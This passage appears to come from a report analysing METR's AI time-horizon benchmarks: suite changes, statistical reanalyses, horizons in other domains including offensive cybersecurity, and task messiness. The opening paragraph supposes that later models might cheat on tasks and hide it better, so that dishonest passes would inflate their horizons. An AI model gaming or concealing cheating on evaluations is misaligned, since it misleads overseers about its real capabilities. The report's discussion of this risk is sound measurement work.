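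The same worry applies to the horizons, because the chart would look the same whether a later model cheats less or only hides its cheating better. Less cheating would make the model's horizon under the standard rule easier to trust, but if the model hides its cheating better, METR will count more dishonest passes as successes, and the horizon will rise without any improvement in the model's ability to do the work.

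### The longer tasks of November 2026

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models are quickly getting better at work that matters for AI research, and that METR is finding it harder to measure how good they are. The new suite, TH2, includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in its original suite. The update also includes open-ended work that calls for judgment, on which models did much worse.

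GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 39 hours is longer than any task in TH1.1, so METR could have measured it on that suite only by extrapolation. A suite also needs tasks much longer than the horizon it measures. When METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours on TH1.1, the longest tasks were between five and six times that length. The same margin for Astra would require tasks of about 220 hours, or more than five work weeks. If horizons keep doubling every 110 days, the required length will double just as often.

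METR can't easily time people on such tasks. In its original suite, a little over half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. At a 50% success rate, three successes on one 40-hour task would take about six attempts, or 240 hours. Thirty such tasks would take 7,200 hours, almost three times the 2,529 hours METR used for the whole original suite. At the $50 to $100 an hour METR paid its HCAST baseliners, wages alone would total $360,000 to $720,000. METR would also have to find skilled professionals who could spend a full week on one task.

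The cost gives METR a strong reason to estimate the lengths of such tasks, and Faisal describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. In METR's earlier checks, about 80% of its staff's estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. For a task estimated at 40 hours, that range is 10 to 160 hours.

A bias shared by the time estimates would matter more than random errors. If METR had estimated all the long tasks at twice their true length, Astra's horizon would be about 20 hours instead of 39. METR can reduce this risk by timing people on at least some of the long tasks and comparing the results with its estimates.

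Changing the suite also makes it harder to compare new horizons with old ones. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, or about 0.6 of a doubling, equal to about 70 days of progress at the current rate. The increase from Claude Mythos Preview (16 hours or more on TH1.1) to Astra (about 39 hours on TH2) is at most 1.3 doublings. If the move to TH2 had as large an effect as GPT-5's change of suite, it could account for about half of that increase.

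Running the same models on both suites is the best protection against this, and METR did it for 14 models in January. It works less well when the new tasks are much longer. GPT-4 would presumably fail every week-long task, so adding those tasks would show only that its horizon is far below a week, which METR already knew. Only models strong enough to pass some of the long tasks can connect them to the old scale, and TH1.1 measured those models least reliably.

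### A comparison with OpenAI's own tasks

OpenAI's internal measurements use a set of tasks that is far from saturated. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that need two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success rates in this range are far more informative about a horizon than rates close to 100%.

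METR's formula converts these rates into rough 50% horizons of about 50 minutes for the March figures and about 2 hours 15 minutes for the October figures, if each band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) is used as its task length. That is 1.4 doublings in seven months, or one every five months. The calculation uses only two bands of tasks and broad averages, so the difference from METR's 3.6 months is not strong evidence of slower progress.

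The difference in level is much larger, with Astra's horizon on METR's suite about 17 times as long as the October estimate for OpenAI's research tasks. METR counts the hours a newcomer would need, which could explain part of the gap. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know their own projects, the same work would count as a much shorter task.

The gap also depends on which jobs OpenAI includes. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 35% of those for launching them and 25% of those for writing code to serve models to users. A different mix of these jobs would give OpenAI a different horizon, even if its agents were just as capable.

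## Independent reanalyses of METR's data

METR publishes its run results for TH1 and TH1.1, along with each task's length and whether that length came from baselines or an estimate. Anyone can therefore recompute the horizons with a different method, and several people have. Most of them get about the same doubling time as METR. They disagree much more about how long the horizons are, especially at 80% success.

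### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They started from the version of METR's formula in which every model has the same slope, because METR (2026) had already found that it predicted unseen results best. They then replaced the logarithm of task length with a curve:

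log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − β × f(log t)

- p is the model's chance of success, and t is the task's length.
- a is the model's ability.
- β is a slope that all the models share.
- f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline that can bend but never fall, and all the models share it.

If f is a straight line, this is METR's formula with a shared slope. METR had also tried splines but fitted a separate one to each model. Nguyen and Fithian think this is why METR's splines predicted no better than its simpler curves.

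They also built a fuller version with item response theory. Each task's difficulty is the value of f for its length plus two random adjustments, one for its family and one for the task itself. This version also allows the results of repeated runs of a task to be correlated.

To test the two versions, they split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. They measured the errors in 12 ways, combining four scoring rules with three task weightings. Both versions did better than the shared-slope formula on all 12 measures, and that formula did better than METR's standard fit on 11. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. All the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis barely changes their horizons.

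The curve f rises almost in a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A model with a three-minute horizon therefore needs only a little more ability to reach 30 minutes, but much more to get from 30 minutes to five hours. Both steps are tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, so they look the same size on a logarithmic chart.

In an invented example, each doubling of task length adds 0.2 units of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes and one unit at all other lengths. A series of models that gains one unit of ability every four months takes about three months to go from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but almost 16 months to go from 30 minutes to 7.5 hours, which is also a 15-fold increase. The horizon's doubling time rises from 24 days to four months, although the models improve at the same pace throughout.

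METR's published chart does not jump like this, because METR draws a straight line through the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian found that its horizons almost exactly match the models' abilities, a, once both are on the same scale (an R² of 0.996). A doubling on METR's chart is close to a fixed step in ability, so the chart is useful for judging the pace of progress. But the straight line makes the minutes less accurate. A model that METR gives a ten-minute horizon may not pass half of all ten-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian say that if f bends, METR's figure is a useful measure of ability but not a time horizon.

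The flat stretch may partly come from the time baseliners spent on instructions and submission, which was a large share of the total on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. If this overhead varies a lot between tasks, the recorded lengths are a poor measure of how hard the work itself is.

The curve could also bend again on tasks longer than 30 hours, the longest in TH1.1. Horizons will rise sharply with little gain in ability if it flattens, or stall while models keep improving if it steepens. The tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 extend into this range, so a doubling from one work week to two may not reflect the same gain in ability as a doubling from one hour to two.

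### Four growth curves that fit equally well

Nguyen and Fithian did not use release dates in their fit or challenge the exponential trend. Jonas Moss did both in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a LessWrong post. Moss also used item response theory, but assumed that difficulty is linear in log task length, and judged from a plot of the tasks that this assumption was decent.

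Moss estimated the models' abilities and the trend together, whereas METR estimates the horizons first and the trend afterwards. Moss used Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with prior assumptions and give a range of plausible values for each quantity. Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. All four fitted the TH1.1 results, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about equally well, but they gave very different dates for future horizons at 50% success.

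| Growth of ability | Effect on horizons | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | Doublings can speed up or slow down; the fit gave a speed-up | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
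| Quadratic | Doublings speed up | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Growth levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss included a 125-year horizon because the AI Futures group uses it in its forecasts to mark an AI that can automate coding. The linear and quadratic curves differ by ten months on when AI will reach a one-month horizon, and by more than two and a half years on when it will reach 125 years. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the estimated date hardly moved from the prior assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

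The linear curve's doubling time is 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), the same as the 131 days METR calculated on TH1.1 for models since 2023. Its date for a one-month horizon still looks late, because at that rate a model with GPT-5.2's horizon of about six hours would reach the 167 working hours METR counts as a month in under two years, by autumn 2027. Moss may have counted all of the roughly 730 hours in a month instead of only the working hours, so the gaps between the curves are more informative than the dates.

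Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's paper, replied that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019 and most of Moss's curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier years. Kwa guessed that the linear curve and a power law with slight acceleration would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined TH1 and TH1.1 data. They still fitted about equally well, although models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a bend that no single smooth curve followed closely.

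Moss's result limits how well METR's data can support forecasts. METR's horizons up to the end of 2025 support a fast recent trend, but they can't show whether it will hold, speed up or level off.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The argument depends on how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. In Moss's model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

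An 80% horizon could therefore mean two things. Moss's "typical" horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty, while the "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of passing a randomly chosen task.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty. Another one-hour task is easier and a third is harder by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so the model's chances on them are 97% and 35%. The average over the three tasks is only 71%, because the chance on the easier task is limited to 100% and rises by 17 points, while the chance on the harder task falls by 45. If the model's chance on the average task were 50%, its chances on the other two would be 88% and 12%, and the average would stay at 50%. In Moss's model, the 50% horizon for tasks of average difficulty is therefore the same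 as the 50% horizon averaged over all tasks, while the two 80% horizons are far apart.

| Model | Moss, typical 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Moss, marginal 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Last model on Moss's chart, probably Claude Opus 4.5 | about 110 minutes | 42 minutes | about 5 minutes |

Moss thought METR was calculating something like the typical horizon, while users need the marginal one. Kwa answered that METR's method is closer to the marginal one. METR fits its curve to every run on every task of a given length, including the unusually hard tasks, without calculating an average difficulty. In the example above, METR would be fitting its curve to 71%, not 80%. Moss accepted that METR does not calculate the typical horizon, but doubted that a simple curve could capture the marginal one either.

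Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to use and had calculated it with a separate Bayesian model. Barry's 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's 80% horizon for the last model on the chart was about an eighth as long as METR's. Barry's 50% horizons were also often somewhat longer than METR's, though mostly within the uncertainty.

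Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose lengths METR had estimated rather than timed. If METR records a task as taking 20 minutes when it would take people two hours, models will often fail it, and it will look like a 20-minute task that is unusually hard for AI. Moss's model used one measure of spread for all the tasks, so errors of this kind made difficulty look more variable and shortened the marginal horizons. Barry treated the estimated tasks separately and calculated horizons only for tasks that people had been timed completing. Moss agreed that this could explain the difference.

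The estimates may be very rough. Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates fell within a factor of three of the measured time. METR later checked its staff's estimates and found them somewhat more accurate.

Barry's explanation is persuasive and makes a tenfold overstatement unlikely. METR's own alternative curves and noise correction also tended to raise 80% horizons, but Barry worked on those too, so they aren't an outside check. The difference between the marginal and typical definitions matters less for forecasts than for anyone deciding what to delegate today. Using the marginal definition delays the forecast date of a one-month 80% horizon by 20 months under Moss's linear curve, from February 2029 to October 2030, and by 11 months under the quadratic curve.

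### Carrying the human times through

Moss treated the human times as exact, as METR does, and warned that this made the intervals too narrow. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler addressed this problem with a reanalysis that accounted for the small number of successful attempts behind each task length, the failed attempts, and the lengths that were only estimates. It included the extra uncertainty in the horizons and the trend. AI wrote nearly all the code, which is public.

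The uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had expected an increase and said that different conventions for human times could change a horizon by more than a quarter.

METR's correction for noise instead lowers the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%. If the two corrections multiply, a 10-hour horizon would fall to 7 hours and then rise to between 9 and 10.3 hours. METR's published horizons may therefore be closer to the truth than either correction alone implies.

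No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. A change of up to 10% would put the 110-day doubling time reported in November 2026 between 99 and 121 days.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could still change the doubling time, and the post asked METR for the data to check. If this bias made the tasks near Claude Opus 4.5's horizon look a third shorter than they are, but left those near GPT-4's horizon unchanged, Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon would be 1.5 times the estimate, and the doubling time between the two models would fall from 151 days to about 139. Correcting for the bias would require knowing who made each attempt, to estimate how fast each person works. Even then, the evidence would be thin, since baseliners made only about four attempts each on the HCAST tasks.

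Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate who extended Moss's model, found the individual human times for each task in METR's online repository. Critics had thought this data was missing, and Moss had wanted it instead of one average per task. Extreme times, particularly very slow ones, are more common than under the bell curve that METR assumes for the logarithms of the times. Student's t-distribution, which allows for more extreme values, fitted much better. METR's noise correction relies on the bell curve, so it may understate the errors in a few of the task lengths.

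Korenblit also fitted a trend with a bend in it, which Moss had skipped to save computing time. The best-fitting bend was in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times as steep as before. A method for combining competing models gave the bent line 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%. Korenblit called this a lean toward the bent line, since the two fitted almost equally well. This is some support for a faster trend since 2024, but weaker than the chart appears to show.

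### Survival curves and the human benchmark

Another refit of METR's data, from January 2026, led Ord to give up the half-life model of AI agents. The refit used a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to change as a task goes on. The risk is constant if the curve's parameter κ (kappa) is 1 and falls over time if κ is less than 1.

κ was below 1 for every model. It was 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the human baseliners. Taken literally, these values mean that people who get through the early part of a task rarely fail later, while AI agents remain more likely to fail. But a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, which was also Zhao's objection to Ord.

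The Weibull and logistic curves fitted the data about equally well, and each fitted better for seven of the 14 models. They give similar horizons at success rates between 20% and 80%, but at 99.9% the Weibull horizons are at least ten times shorter. Telling the curves apart at such high success rates could take more than 10,000 easy tasks, compared with the 228 tasks in TH1.1.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post by another outside analyst, defined a model's horizon as the longest task at which the model is more reliable than METR's human baseliners, instead of using a fixed success rate. This is the point where the fitted curves for the model and the baseliners cross. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The post suggested that models would match people on tasks of all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027,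 with substantial uncertainty.

The new horizon grows faster largely because the success curves for people and the model have similar slopes, so a small shift in one moves their crossing point a long way. Suppose the baseliners have a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 0.5, while an AI model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.75. The model is more reliable than people on tasks of up to 27 minutes. If its 50% horizon doubles to two hours, the crossing point moves to about three and a half hours, eight times as long. With these slopes, every doubling of the ordinary horizon doubles the new one three times.

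This measure also depends heavily on why the baseliners failed. If they failed largely because of the pay scheme, as METR argues, people paid to persist would have a higher curve at long task lengths, and the crossing point would be at a much shorter task length.

### What refitting can settle

The reanalyses mostly agree on the doubling time when they keep METR's definition of a horizon, but they differ on horizons at high success rates and on how horizons will change in the future.

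| Reanalysis | What it changed | What moved | What stayed about the same | Data it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Fithian | Let difficulty follow a curve | 50% horizons of about 2 to 15 minutes | Horizons of the strongest models | Tasks longer than 30 hours, to see whether the curve bends again |
| Moss | Let tasks of the same length differ; tried four growth curves | 80% horizons, down about tenfold; forecasts | Doubling time, at 4.3 months | Results from later models; better human times |
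| Barry | Let tasks differ, but separated estimated lengths from timed ones | 80% horizons, up about twofold | 50% horizons, mostly within the uncertainty | Human times for the estimated tasks |
| ErnestScribbler | Allowed for uncertain human times and failed attempts | Horizons, up 28% to 47% when failures count | Doubling time, within 10% | Evidence of which baseliners did the harder tasks |
| Weibull survival fit | Let the risk of failure change during a task | Horizons at 99.9% success, at least ten times shorter | Horizons at 20% to 80% success | Thousands more easy tasks |
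| *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* | Compared models with the baseliners | Doubling time, down to 1.9 months | Nothing comparable | Baseliners with no reason to give up |

The agreement on the doubling time is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of these analyses use METR's tasks, human times and records of which runs passed. Refitting can reveal a poor formula or an overly narrow interval, but it can't correct a task length that METR guessed wrongly or show whether a different set of tasks would give the same trend. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon moved more than any model's horizon did when ErnestScribbler counted failed human attempts.

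Most entries in the last column call for new measurements, although METR may already have the records ErnestScribbler asked for. Measuring new models will distinguish between Moss's growth curves without extra effort, because the curves diverge more each year. Better human times are harder to get. METR only estimated the lengths of 26 long tasks in TH1.1. Getting three successful baselines for each would take at least 1,250 hours of work if half the attempts succeeded, about half as much as METR used for its whole original suite.

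## The same measure on other tasks

METR and several other groups have calculated horizons on other tasks, from maths contests to breaking into computer systems. Few of them timed people as METR did for its own suite, and many of the differences between their results come from the human times they used.

### SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real issues from large open-source projects such as matplotlib and django. They used published results for six models and based the human times on labels from OpenAI's annotators, who had sorted the tasks into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. They gave each task the geometric mean of its band's limits, which was 3.9 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours or 8 hours.

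On these tasks, horizons doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the 2024 models gave a doubling time of 143 days.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 50 seconds |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
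| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

The two suites give roughly the same horizon for o1 but differ more than sevenfold for the two oldest models. The time labels are probably the cause, since they are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. When METR's contractors tried six of the tasks, the four labeled as under 15 minutes took them 33 minutes on average, over eight times the 3.9 minutes used in the calculation. The two labeled as one to four hours took 132 minutes, close to the 120 used. Weak models' horizons depend on the easy tasks, so labels that are too short make those models look worse than they are and make later progress look faster than it was.

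The assumed lengths of 3.9 and 120 minutes are 4.9 doublings apart, while the contractors' times of 33 and 132 minutes are only two doublings apart. If the gaps between all the assumed lengths shrank in the same proportion, the doubling time would rise from 70 days to about 170. Six tasks are too few to make this rough correction reliable, but they are enough to show that the 70-day figure could come entirely from the assumed lengths.

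### Nine benchmarks with approximate lengths

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) made a broader comparison, using nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some indication of how long the tasks take people. It took the human times from whatever sources were available.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Maths contest questions | Thomas Kwa's own times on 28 questions, 24 of them answered correctly |
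| Mock AIME | A harder maths contest with 15 questions in three hours | An estimate of how contestants should divide the three hours |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Kwa's typical times on similar problems: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | The average of two experts' times for each question |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer by looking at its screen | The length of human demonstrations |
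| Tesla FSD | Self-driving | Distance driven, at assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |

METR also changed how it treats human failures. It ignores them on its own suite, but for three of these benchmarks it divided the human time by the human success rate. This gives the total time people would spend if they tried one after another until somebody succeeded. The change has a large effect on Mock AIME. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, or 24 minutes. It also assumed that only 10% of the contestants it had in mind would get this last question right, so the question counts as about four hours of work.

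The scores were a further problem. When METR had results for separate groups of tasks, such as easy, medium and hard, it could estimate both a model's horizon and its slope. Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage, which many combinations of horizon and slope could produce. METR then assumed the average slope from its own suite, at which the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 with each doubling of task length, and searched for the horizon that would give the published score. (METR writes this slope as 0.6, using base-2 logarithms. It is about 0.87 in the natural logarithms of the formula above.)

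The assumption does little harm when a model passes about half the tasks but can be badly wrong when it passes nearly all of them. Take an invented benchmark with equal numbers of 5-, 20- and 80-minute tasks, and suppose the true slope is 1.7, twice what METR assumes:

| Overall score | Horizon with the assumed slope, 0.87 | Horizon with the true slope, 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 minutes | 31 minutes |
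| 90% | 6.3 hours | 2.4 hours |

Under the approximate method, a model whose score improves from 60% to 90% appears to lengthen its horizon more than tenfold, when the true increase is less than fivefold. METR saw this kind of overestimate on LiveCodeBench, where the method gave o4-mini a much longer horizon than the fuller calculation did. On METR's own suite, the approximate horizons were always within a factor of two of the published ones and usually within 25%.

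METR found horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes in maths, science questions and programming, doubling every two to six months. Its own suite was near the middle of this group. Horizons for operating a computer or a website were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. Poor tools are one possible reason for the gap, since the OSWorld paper reported inaccurate mouse clicks in over 75% of the failures it sampled. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR calculated that horizon from the average time between driver interventions, assuming a constant risk of failure, as Ord's half-life model does.

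METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. There is reasonable evidence that time horizons have grown similarly across intellectual work, but it doesn't establish a single rate. On LiveCodeBench, for instance, success fell with task length far more steeply than on METR's suite. METR had assumed that hard LiveCodeBench problems take people five times as long as easy ones, but the ratio would have to be about 40 for the two slopes to match. METR thought that unlikely, but any ratio above five would mean that time horizons on LiveCodeBench had grown faster than it calculated.

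On some tasks the method breaks down because longer tasks aren't much harder for AI. METR excluded benchmarks where, for most models, doubling the task length reduced the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28. The clearest case is video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, which implies a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR suspected that a question about a long video needs no more steps than one about a short video. To test whether irrelevant footage was the reason instead, it ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions whose authors had marked the relevant segments. The length of those segments also made almost no difference to the model's success. Running time is also a poor estimate of how long a person would need, because people can skip through the footage.

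The price of a job was no better as a substitute. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, price had no significant relationship to o1's success, so METR advised against calculating a "task value horizon".

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has attracted the most work outside METR. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied the method to five benchmarks with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons doubled about every five months. Most of the human times were estimates, and Peters based many of them on "first blood" times, the time the fastest team in a hacking competition took to solve a problem. A reader pointed out that these are much shorter than a typical expert's time. Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason the horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

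Peters then set out to improve the study. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists its limitations, which also included giving each model only one attempt per task. The work led to a new nonprofit, Lyptus Research, and a new study in which ten security professionals took part. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the new study used 291 tasks and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

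Model progress alone can't explain an increase from six minutes to three hours. At 5.7 months per doubling, the six-minute horizon of mid-2025 would have grown to about 16 minutes by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. The remaining elevenfold difference must come mostly from the changes in method, including the human times. The two studies' doubling times differ much less. The first gave about five months for models released over the previous five years, and the second gave 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 since 2024.

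The doubling time since 2019 depends heavily on GPT-2, which had a horizon of 30 seconds in the new study and two seconds in METR's. With a two-second horizon for GPT-2, the new study's doubling time would be about 6.8 months instead of 9.8.

Horizons also depend heavily on how many tokens a model can use. The three-hour horizons are for a budget of two million tokens per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder, an increase equal to ten months of progress at the measured rate. METR instead tries to give models enough tokens that more would not help.

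The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures 80% time horizons on self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. It deliberately keeps the budget low, at 2.5 million tokens per task, so that results stay comparable over time. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

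In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, a figure the British government also publicized. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for models since late 2024. Leaving out each model in turn gave estimates between 4.1 and 5 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons for models from o1-preview onwards, so two suites with different tasks and separate human completion times gave nearly the same result.

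Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its suite was running out of hard tasks. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours, and few people have worked through them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and once AISI removed the token limit, it always completed the sixth too. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

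AISI also has harder tests, called cyber ranges, in which a model attacks a small simulated company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a range that no model had solved before in three of ten. Two ranges are too few for AISI to calculate a time horizon, but the results make it less likely that the high scores on the narrow tasks were a quirk of those tasks. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a protected system.

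### A check without human times

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks using item response theory. It uses only the models' scores, not how long tasks take humans. Its scale is arbitrary, like that of an IQ test, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Growth in the best ECI score also sped up in 2024, from about 8 points a year before April to about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies the same kind of analysis to METR's horizons and finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

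GPT-4 had an ECI of 125.8 and a horizon of 3.5 minutes on TH1.1, and GPT-5 had an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes, which works out to about 4 ECI points for each doubling of the horizon. If ECI rose 15 points a year, horizons would double every 3.3 months, and if it rose 8 points a year, they would double about every six months. These are close to METR's doubling times since 2024 and since 2019, respectively, but the match is partly built in because the conversion uses METR's horizons. The conversion also hides differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have almost identical ECI scores, but METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is 50% longer.

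Epoch AI tested the acceleration more carefully in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight growth curves to the early data for each of four measures, used them to predict later models' results, and repeated this as it added data. For the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of maths benchmarks, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

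The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for it, so a change in pace would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that sped up are mostly about programming and maths, where a program can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. The forum post *General capability* similarly objects to the ECI because models shape which benchmarks exist and the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions.

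The ECI is therefore good evidence that the speed-up in METR's chart did not come from the human completion times METR used or the tasks it chose, but it is much weaker evidence of a speed-up on work that is hard to score.

### Predicting METR's horizons

If horizons track general ability, other benchmarks should predict them. In February 2026, one forecaster tried this for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR had published either horizon. The method had three steps:

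1. Add four newer benchmarks to the ECI data and estimate each model's ability from ten benchmarks of agentic work or difficult reasoning.
2. Fit a line relating ability to the logarithm of METR's horizon, using eight models from 2025 and giving more weight to the stronger ones.
3. Read off the horizons that the line implies for the new models.

The line matched the horizons of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 well, but both were among the models used to fit it. The forecaster had only a few scores for the new models, most of them chosen and published by the developers. The line put Claude Opus 4.6 far above the 7.9 hours that the forecaster's followers guessed in a poll, largely because of a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles. The forecaster suspected Anthropic of publishing its most flattering results and lowered the prediction to about 8.7 hours.

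METR's corrected estimate was 12 hours, so the poll's and the forecaster's estimates were both too low. The line had pointed in the right direction, but its results were sensitive to new scores. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, which changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks. The refitted line put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, reversing their original order, although neither model had changed.

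METR's estimate is so uncertain that it is hard to say how wrong the forecast was. METR's noise correction and its fixed-slope method both put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours, closer to the forecaster's 8.7 than to the published 12.

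## Messy tasks, judgment and work that a program cannot score

The benchmarks that support METR's trend mostly have answers that a program can check. Programmers also have to make many judgments that can't be checked this way, such as whether others will be able to maintain a piece of code or whether a project is worth starting. METR has tried several ways to find out how much worse models do on such work and whether they are also improving at it more slowly.

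### What the suite leaves out

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. Witkin credits them for disclosing these differences but calls the tasks contrived. The examples in the last column are illustrations that do not come from METR.

| Difference | In METR's suite | What a programmer might face at work |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring | A program scores every task, which restricts the format of solutions and leaves less room for value judgments | A colleague rejects working code because it is too hard to read |
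| No other agents | Each agent works alone, with nobody to coordinate or compete with | Two teams need incompatible changes to the same file |
| Loose limits on resources | No SWAA task, and few HCAST tasks, depend on using something scarce efficiently | The computing budget allows only one full test |
| Forgiving of mistakes | Very few tasks punish an error heavily | A wrong command deletes customers' data |
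| Static surroundings | Little changes unless the agent changes it | A supplier alters its software halfway through the project |

METR runs about a thousand attempts for each model, so having experts judge every one would be slow and expensive. Naam argues that relying on mechanical scoring biases AI benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, even within computer science.

Most of these differences probably make METR's tasks easier than real ones. The "blackbox" and "symbolic regression" tasks, which do limit the agent's resources, were among the hardest for their length.

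### Sixteen features of an untidy task

To measure the effect of such differences, Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 yes-or-no features that make up a task's messiness score. They include whether the task limits the agent's resources, whether it is novel, and whether its environment changes while the agent works. In the transcripts of failed runs, agents had also struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to find relevant information themselves.

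The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. For tasks of a minute or more, doubling the length lowered it by about 7.6 points. The two figures come from different analyses, but one messiness point seems to make a task harder by roughly as much as doubling its length. A one-hour task with three more messiness points than usual would then be about as hard for a model as an ordinary eight-hour task.

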